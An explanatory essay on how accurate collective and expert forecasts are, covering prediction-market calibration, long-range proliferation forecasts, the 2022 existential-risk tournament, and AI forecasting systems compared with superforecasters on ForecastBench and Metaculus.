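In October 2026 PNAS published the largest study yet of whether collective forecasts match what happens. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University examined about a million resolved questions from Metaculus and three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold). The questions covered twelve fields, and the forecasts were made from a few hours to several years ahead. According to the paper's summary, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

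The study measured crowds and markets without separating out superforecasters, so it can't show whether they would have done better. It is still relevant to the older dispute about one-off events, because it checks calibration on far more of them than any tournament had. *The knowability of the future*, apparently an earlier version of the paper, concludes that the future may be "statistically knowable" earlier and more broadly than people often assume. The published summary is more modest and adds that the platforms offer no certainty about individual events.

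According to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the markets' forecasts were well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They later became more accurate mainly because traders got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, rightly objects that good calibration alone is weak evidence of foresight. The traders' later improvement at distinguishing these events is better evidence that the markets contained information.

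The good average also hides errors in opposite directions. The platforms' probabilities were too high for events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events connected with elections. Suppose a platform gives a probability of 30% to each of 100 conflict events and 100 election events, and 24 of the conflict events and 36 of the election events happen. In total, 60 of the 200 events happen, which is exactly 30%, so the platform looks perfect overall even though it is wrong in both fields.

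Markets may overestimate the chance of dramatic events partly because traders can earn little by correcting the price. Suppose a contract on a disaster this year costs 3 cents with seven months to go, and an informed trader thinks the true chance is 1%. She can buy the opposite contract for 97 cents and hold it until the end of the year for an expected gain of 2 cents. That is a return of about 2%, roughly what a savings account at 4% would earn over the same period, so she has little reason to make the trade unless the platform pays interest. Fear can also push prices up. Ahart (2026) reports in *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* that after an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance of a declared pandemic that year at 19%. By early June it was 5%, still well above what an infectious-disease researcher she interviewed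 thought likely.

Other tests confirm that accuracy depends on the subject. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, found that markets did worse than simple rules on infectious disease, where traders usually lack expertise. Markets did well on the weather. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*, used five years of Kalshi prices for seven American cities. The market beat the best single public forecast in six of them, and across all seven its typical error was about 10% smaller after one hour of trading. Weather traders learn the answer every day, which must help. They can also read and combine every public forecast, so averaging again explains part of the result.

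The bias on conflict has the most serious consequences, because people increasingly look to these platforms to learn whether a crisis will turn violent, as Rao (2026) observes in *Revenge of the Experts*. An obvious remedy is to lower every forecast of conflict a little, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 shows the risk. A Russian build-up near the border in the spring of 2021 had ended without an invasion, while in early 2022 the US government was publicly warning of one. If a crowd had put the invasion at 60%, a user might have cut this to 50% because only half of the conflicts given 60% usually happen. Over many such questions, this correction improves the score by an average of 0.02 on the 0–2 scale, but on Ukraine it would have made the score worse by 0.18. The user would still have been right to make it if the bias were as large for invasions as for conflict questions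 in general. Major invasions are so rare that even a million questions contain few that could be used to check this.

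## Long-range and catastrophic-risk forecasts

Governments also want probabilities for events that, unlike major invasions, have happened once or never, such as a full-scale nuclear war or a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. These forecasts are often for dates decades away, so they cannot be scored in time to show whom to trust now. The events are also so rare that even a long record of scores reveals little about a forecaster's skill at predicting them.

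### How many forecasts separate 0.1% from 1%

Suppose one forecaster gives 0.1% to every disaster on a long list and another gives 1%, and that the disasters are independent. Even if 1% is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 disasters happens, so 100 questions may not show which forecaster is better. If there are still no disasters after 300 questions, 1% begins to look wrong, since it implied only a 5% chance of that result. But if exactly one of the 300 happens, the result hardly favours either forecaster, since it had a probability of 22% under the 0.1% forecasts and 15% under the 1% forecasts.

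If one forecaster gives each of a set of possible disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance, a test needs about 630 questions to identify the right forecaster at least 95% of the time, whichever one it is. Three or more disasters would favour the 1% forecast, and two or fewer would favour the 0.1% forecast. The US tournament had little more than 500 questions in four years, mostly about ordinary politics and economics.

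The Brier score barely separates a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. If 1% is right, a forecaster who says 0.1% scores worse by an average of only 0.00008 on the 0–1 scale. The logarithmic rule penalises her more heavily, but only when a disaster happens, so evaluators still have to wait for one before that penalty shows up in her score.

Forecasts of the yearly risk of a single kind of disaster have to be tested over many years instead of many questions. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk was 1% a year, and each year was independent of the last, the probability of going 81 years without such use was 44%, compared with 92% if the risk was 0.1% a year. This record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one.

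### Experts' forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that past long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to judge, and that the data needed to check the others may no longer exist. Tetlock, however, had collected some precise forecasts in 1988 and 1997, when he asked small groups to look up to 25 years ahead as a sideline to his study of expert political forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last of them fell due in 2022.

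The researchers chose questions about things that change slowly, since nobody could expect to name the US president 25 years in advance. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 forecast whether each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede or a border would move. People counted as specialists if they had spent a good part of their career on the subject (in 1988) or had written about it (in 1997). By these criteria, there were 15 specialists on nuclear proliferation and nine on borders.

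Three countries crossed the nuclear threshold: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Borders changed in nine of the 40 cases. The table gives average Brier scores on the 0–1 scale. The base-rate rule's forecast is always the actual frequency of such changes over the period. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so the rule has an advantage over the forecasters.

| | Base-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
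|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On proliferation, the specialists matched the rule at five years and clearly beat it at 10 and 25. Over 25 years, they gave higher average probabilities than non-specialists to changes that happened (72% against 52%) and lower ones to changes that did not (9% against 13%), so they were not simply predicting proliferation everywhere. On borders, both groups beat the rule, but specialists did no better than non-specialists at any horizon. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics of border changes.

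The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. About half of the specialists' lead on 25-year forecasts comes from three countries, and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. The statistical tests treat 126 scores as independent, although each country appears at three horizons and most appear in both years. The researchers also chose questions to give forecasters a fair chance, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

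The participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. The study therefore offers no evidence that anyone can tell 0.1% from 1%, though it does show that some people could tell likely proliferators from unlikely ones decades ahead.

It also tested whether people understood how risk accumulates. If the risk stays constant and each period is independent, a probability f for one period becomes

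1 − (1 − f)^T

over T periods. A 10% chance in five years thus implies 19% in ten years and 41% in 25. Most people whose first forecast was 10% or more raised their later ones too little. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists gave 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. For the next 100 years, both groups gave about 40%. No one used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the specialists scored better. But they had given that outcome an 89% chance and the others had given it 82%, so it is almost no reason to prefer one group's forecasts. If someone had used a nuclear weapon before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 on the 0–1 scale against 0.73 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues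 recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions because it penalizes forecasters more heavily for giving a very low probability to a catastrophe that then happens.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, to which Tetlock belongs, then asked for forecasts that most participants will not live to see scored. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats to humanity from nuclear weapons, pathogens, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in these fields. The institute reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in its introduction to the results, but it probably swapped the two figures, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI.

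Over the tournament's four stages, participants worked in teams to refine their own forecasts and explanations. Each team wrote a summary of its main arguments. The organisers wanted the two groups to learn from each other, so they rewarded accuracy and also gave prizes to people whose explanations made other participants' forecasts more accurate.

The organisers could check forecasts about the next few years against what happened. For questions about 2050 and 2100, the outcomes would come too late to use for prizes, and no one could collect a prize after human extinction. To reward careful forecasting on these questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the basic version. The organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into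 two teams, each team predicts the other's median forecast, and both get their scores within days. If each team expects the other to look for the right answer, its best strategy is to look for it too.

The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards teams for matching each other's forecasts, whether or not those forecasts are accurate. Suppose a week's research would point to a risk of 4%, but each team expects the other to skip the research and write 1%. Both then do best by writing 1%, and a team that does the research and reports 4% scores worse. Karger and colleagues propose rules to make such shortcuts, and outright collusion, impractical or unattractive. Even under those rules, two honest and hard-working teams that share a mistaken assumption will earn excellent scores. Reciprocal scores have correlated with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they do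 over decades.

### What the two groups forecast

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives each group's median probability by 2100. The experts' AI figures come from about 30 AI specialists.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
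| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Scott Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that the groups largely agreed on questions that past data could inform, such as global warming and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, but disagreed about things that had never happened.

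Humanity's survival to 2100 would do little to settle the disagreement over the risk of human extinction from AI by that date. Someone who now finds estimates of 0.38% and 3% equally plausible should then lower the probability that the 3% estimate was right only from 50% to 49.3%.

Reciprocal scores seemed to support the lower estimates, because among both superforecasters and experts, those who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower risks. The best-scoring fifth of the superforecasters put the risk of extinction through AI at 0.088%, and the best-scoring fifth of the AI experts, only five people, at 0.24%. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, rightly cautions that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small group who have spent years discussing forecasts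 together, so their scores may partly measure how well they know one another.

The experts were not a representative sample either. According to the full report, as quoted in comments on the institute's announcement, about 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about human extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% against 19%. Forecasts can depend as much on who takes part as on how they forecast. Metaculus users put the chance of a similar catastrophe at 30% in the summer of 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten, which was higher than either group's estimate in the tournament.

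Answers this small may also depend on the form of the question. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff replied in the comments that the format probably affected the tournament's participants less, since the experts had thought about these risks before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is likely, but even if the effect were a thousand times smaller, it would still change the estimates by a factor of a thousand.

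### Why debate changed so little

Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think people looked for evidence to confirm their views when they faced little risk of an embarrassing score. They report in support that those most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The same people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

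Participants give more mundane reasons. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more concerned about AI, wrote that the arguments were spread too thinly over 59 questions. He had wanted to focus on a few points that divided the two sides, such as how suddenly AI might surpass humans. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype. Another participant said he waited more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time they came.

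These complaints suggest that a better-run debate might have achieved more, but two later attempts give little reason to expect so. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the organisers asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and most did not. The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The institute asked the two groups to work together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

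Such questions are hard to find because people who disagree about 2100 often expect much the same by 2030, and an event's outcome cannot favour either side if both gave it the same probability. The full report on the 2022 tournament had already found that the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range indicators.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The total of 172 apparently counts each date on a question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

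But individual participants failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, as Tetlock's experts had decades earlier. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, on which such rules do well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

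Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probabilities they had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
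| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the Olympiad question were scored as yes-or-no on the 0–2 scale, the forecasts would receive 1.91 and 1.67. The experts were also wrong, but by less on all four questions.

On climate technology, superforecasters were more accurate than experts, the reverse of the AI results. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This pattern would also appear if specialists were generally optimistic about their own technology,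 so the AI results alone are weak evidence that experts have better foresight.

### One error or four

How much the AI results count against the superforecasters depends on how far the four questions measured the same thing. If the questions were independent, multiplying the probabilities shows that the superforecasters gave the whole set of results about 1 chance in 32,000 and the experts about 1 in 500. The results would then favour the experts by 65 to 1.

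However, all four depended on how fast AI systems improved. At the other extreme, suppose that whenever AI wins gold at the Olympiad, it also does this well on the other three tests. The probability of all four is then the probability of the gold medal, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%, so the results favour the experts by less than four to one.

The second figure is probably closer to the truth, since one misjudgement about the pace of progress would explain all four misses. The misses therefore count as little more than one error among the 38 questions in an assessment of the participants' general calibration. The error is more serious for anyone using their AI forecasts, because the same mistaken assumption would affect every later forecast that relies on it.

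Even so, correcting that assumption would not bring the two sides together. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or had transformed the economy as profoundly. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction through AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure therefore went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. Most of the disagreement was about what advanced AI would do, which scores on mathematics tests do not measure.

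### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

Participants' accuracy on the tournament questions that have resolved does not show which side to trust about long-term risks. The institute found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and estimates of those risks, and the most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. Alexander had also singled out a few forecasters with strong results in his own contests, including Samotsvety and Metaculus. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that these gave higher risks from AI than the average superforecaster. That sample is small and hand-picked, but it is another reason not to treat the superforecasters' median as representative of good forecasters in general.

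These correlations compare accuracy with opinions, so they do not show whether people who are accurate over two years are also accurate over twenty. Nobody can check that for this group until much later. The nearest evidence is the study of proliferation and borders. The proliferation specialists were ahead at five years and still ahead at 25, while the border specialists never had a lead. This suggests that an early advantage can last when it comes from knowledge that stays relevant. But the study compares one group in each of two fields, on events that had precedents, and none of the participants were selected for their past scores, as superforecasters are.

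The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, allowing the first comparison of the participants' accuracy over eight years with their accuracy over two or three. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) exists. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the experts 9%. A "yes" would therefore be much stronger evidence in favour of the experts (9 to 1) than a "no" would be in favour of the superforecasters (99 to 91).

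## AI systems compared with superforecasters, 2024–2026

Researchers test AI forecasters on questions that mostly resolve within weeks or months, so they don't have to wait decades for results. These questions also avoid a common flaw in AI tests, because a language model's training data may include the answers to an old exam but can't include the result of an election that hasn't happened yet. Superforecasters became the benchmark because few other people have such a long record of accurate, scored forecasts. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) compares these tests with Tetlock's original study, since language models are as good as experts at justifying almost any forecast.

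The main comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded and leads as president. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, explains how it works. Every two weeks the institute gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over 30 days than its average for the previous year. The other half are "market questions" from Metaculus, Polymarket, Manifold and RAND's platform, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date. Both halves count equally.

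The superforecasters answered only one set of questions, in July 2024, and today's AI systems answer different ones. The institute therefore adjusts each score for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score on the day forecasts were due. Suppose the market's probability was 30%, a system's forecast was 20%, and the event did not happen. On the 0–1 scale, the market scores 0.09 and the system 0.04, so the system's adjusted score is −0.05. A negative score means the system beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how forecasters did on them.

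### From a clear gap to parity

In 2024, the median forecast from a sample of the public ranked second on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters and ahead of every language model. By October 2025, the public median had fallen to 22nd. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 on the 0–1 scale, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected models to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* reported that a system built for forecasting had already matched them.

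The Forecasting Research Institute announced its own finding in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It calculated the probability that chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The probability was 41% for the top system, from Cassi AI, 16% and 15% for two entries from xAI, and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually require a probability below 5% before they call a difference real.

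The data are too limited for these p-values to show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good. By August 2026 only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and these made up half of their overall score. The institute warned that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 "grows less reliable over time".

Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, but early rankings can fall. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on that board in March 2026, and only one remained there in mid-April. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who told the institute that some system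 will eventually pass the mark by chance if the institute tests enough of them.

By September, according to Harford, the superforecasters scored 68.9 on the Brier Index, the best AI system 68.8 and the public 62.8, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.097, 0.097 and 0.138 on the 0–1 scale. Language models without special tuning scored a little over 61, so only purpose-built systems had roughly matched the superforecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put general-purpose models about six months behind the purpose-built systems.

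### Good Judgment Inc's objections

Good Judgment Inc sells superforecasters' work, so it stands to lose business if buyers think AI is as good. It published its objections in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* in April 2026 and repeated them after the July announcement. Several are sound despite the company's commercial interest.

The company calls the human score a frozen snapshot. The main weakness of the comparison is that humans and AI answered different questions, so the result depends on the difficulty adjustment. The human score's age alone does not make the comparison unfair, since there is little reason to think that superforecasters have improved much in two years.

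Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters answered many questions in little time, largely alone and with hardly any updating. About eight people answered each question, while the company normally assigns at least 16, who can challenge each other and revise their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's experiments with teams support this objection. But ForecastBench uses the superforecasters' median, which gives them most of the benefit of combining forecasts. The July result therefore compares AI systems with a small group of superforecasters who worked quickly and separately. It tests their judgement fairly, but not the whole method.

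Its criticism of the questions is stronger. All of them have yes-or-no answers, and those that have resolved are mostly short-range. Many concern subjects with plentiful data, including some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Developers can also now tune their systems to the known format and sources of the dataset questions, an advantage the superforecasters did not have in 2024.

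New human forecasts would remove the first objection. The institute promised a new round of forecasts from superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford reported that it was collecting them. It had apparently published no results by early December.

### Whether the systems copy the market

ForecastBench's main leaderboard lets entrants see each market question's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A high correlation alone could mean that two good forecasters agree, but so many exact matches are hard to explain without copying. Good Judgment argues that the leading systems of 2026 may also be copying market prices.

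Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, tested this charge on the institute's published data in *The Copier Line*. The analysis first looked at the institute's own basic models, which answer the same questions with and without the market price. Without the price, they typically scored 51.5 on the Brier Index for market questions, barely better than always saying 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, so most of their apparent skill came from the price. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged, so their own adjustments lowered their score.

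Dominus then compared 527 entrants with the market, and 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 90 entrants were not clearly worse than the market, and about two of them should appear to beat it by chance even if none had a real advantage. The two that did were Cassi's system, with an adjusted score of −0.022 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median, with −0.017 (p = 0.017).

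Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system should be judged without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out partly for its success on market questions, probably including many that Dominus used.

The test is also slightly stricter than Dominus describes. The adjusted score compares entrants with the price on the due date, but the price they saw was ten days older and less accurate (0.084 against 0.077 on the 0–1 scale). On the public leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored higher than they would have by repeating the older price. Some may have been lucky, and others may have looked up a newer price.

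The evidence therefore supports the claim that many weaker systems copy market prices, but it doesn't settle whether the best ones do. If Cassi's lead over the market is real, copying cannot explain it, because a copied price can be no more accurate than the market. *AIA Forecaster* offers better evidence that an AI system can add information the market price lacks. On a separate set of market questions, its system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the market alone.

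The superforecasters had seen the market prices too. One explained a forecast with the words "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their score on these questions therefore also measures how well they improved on those prices.

In a related test, the *Financial Times* had an AI system forecast past US interest-rate decisions, with controls to prevent access to the results. Good Judgment reports that the system did about as well as the market and that the superforecasters did better. According to the system's explanation of its forecast for the April 2026 meeting, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Its probability for the September 2025 cut, which the superforecasters had thought certain, dipped below 90%.

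Good Judgment concludes that an AI system tied to market prices cannot resist a market's overreaction. This conclusion holds for a system that only follows prices, but developers can give a system other evidence and make it rely less on the market. The test also covered only one system and few decisions.

### Live contests on Metaculus

Metaculus gives people and machines the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of the old human forecasts. It compares ten of its Pro Forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, with the ten bots (automated forecasting systems) that did best on other questions from the same season. In spring 2026, the two teams answered the same 99 scored questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it and see each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes without seeing what the professionals had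 said.

Each team's forecast is usually the median of its members' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

where both are the probabilities given to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 80% and the bots 65%, the bots score −21. A negative average means that the professionals were ahead. The results for the first five contests come from Metaculus, and the latest from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

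| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

In mid-2025 the professionals were clearly ahead. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points per question, equivalent to assigning 80% rather than 79.8% to the outcome that occurred. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time (p = 0.935). The interval calculated from that p-value is consistent with a real lead of up to about six points for either side, but not one as large as the professionals had in 2025. Good Judgment was describing the earlier results when it wrote in July 2026 that the professionals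 had led every quarterly contest "by a large margin".

The best individual professionals were still ahead of the bots. They took the top four places and six of the top ten in summer 2026, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a public competition. They held five of the top ten places in August 2026, according to de Neufville. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people, but he now thinks they are close. Rankings in the Cup depend partly on how many questions a forecaster answers. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd among 1,130 people, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

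### Which parts of Tetlock's method carry over

Much of what superforecasters do can be written as instructions for a machine. Metaculus gives all its own bots nearly the same prompt of about 30 lines. In it, Metaculus tells the model to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way the question could resolve as "yes" and one as "no". Metaculus also advises the model to give extra weight to the status quo, a rough substitute for a base rate. The bot usually runs the prompt five times and combines the answers. Cassi's system also splits each question into smaller ones, the first step in Tetlock and Gardner's method.

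A model's accuracy depends on more than its instructions. The prompt has changed little since 2024, but different models using it got very different scores in spring 2026. In all eight pairs that Metaculus tested, the version of a model that did more reasoning beat the standard version. This resembles the Good Judgment Project's findings on training and effort in people.

Averaging forecasts helps bots as it does people, with the same limits. In summer 2026 the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Adding more bots doesn't help if they are worse or make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are likely, since the leading bot makers who answered a survey in the spring all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.

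These tests provide little evidence about how well AI systems update their forecasts. ForecastBench takes one forecast per market question, and Metaculus scores the bots and professionals when a question closes. A machine can easily repeat its research every hour, which should help where people lose interest and leave old forecasts unchanged. But the contests provide no evidence on whether it would change its forecast by the right amount when news arrives.

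The results suggest that accurate short-range forecasting does not require intuition or political experience that only people have. But they do not show that AI systems can forecast without human judgement, because the systems use news that people report and often market prices that people set.

Harford cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised, a benefit that someone who only reads a machine's forecast misses. People may also still be better at deciding what to ask. In Good Judgment's trials, AI systems wrote questions that had ambiguous resolution criteria or relied on data that did not exist. Alexander lists conditional forecasts as another open problem for AI, though superforecasters have no long scored record on them either.
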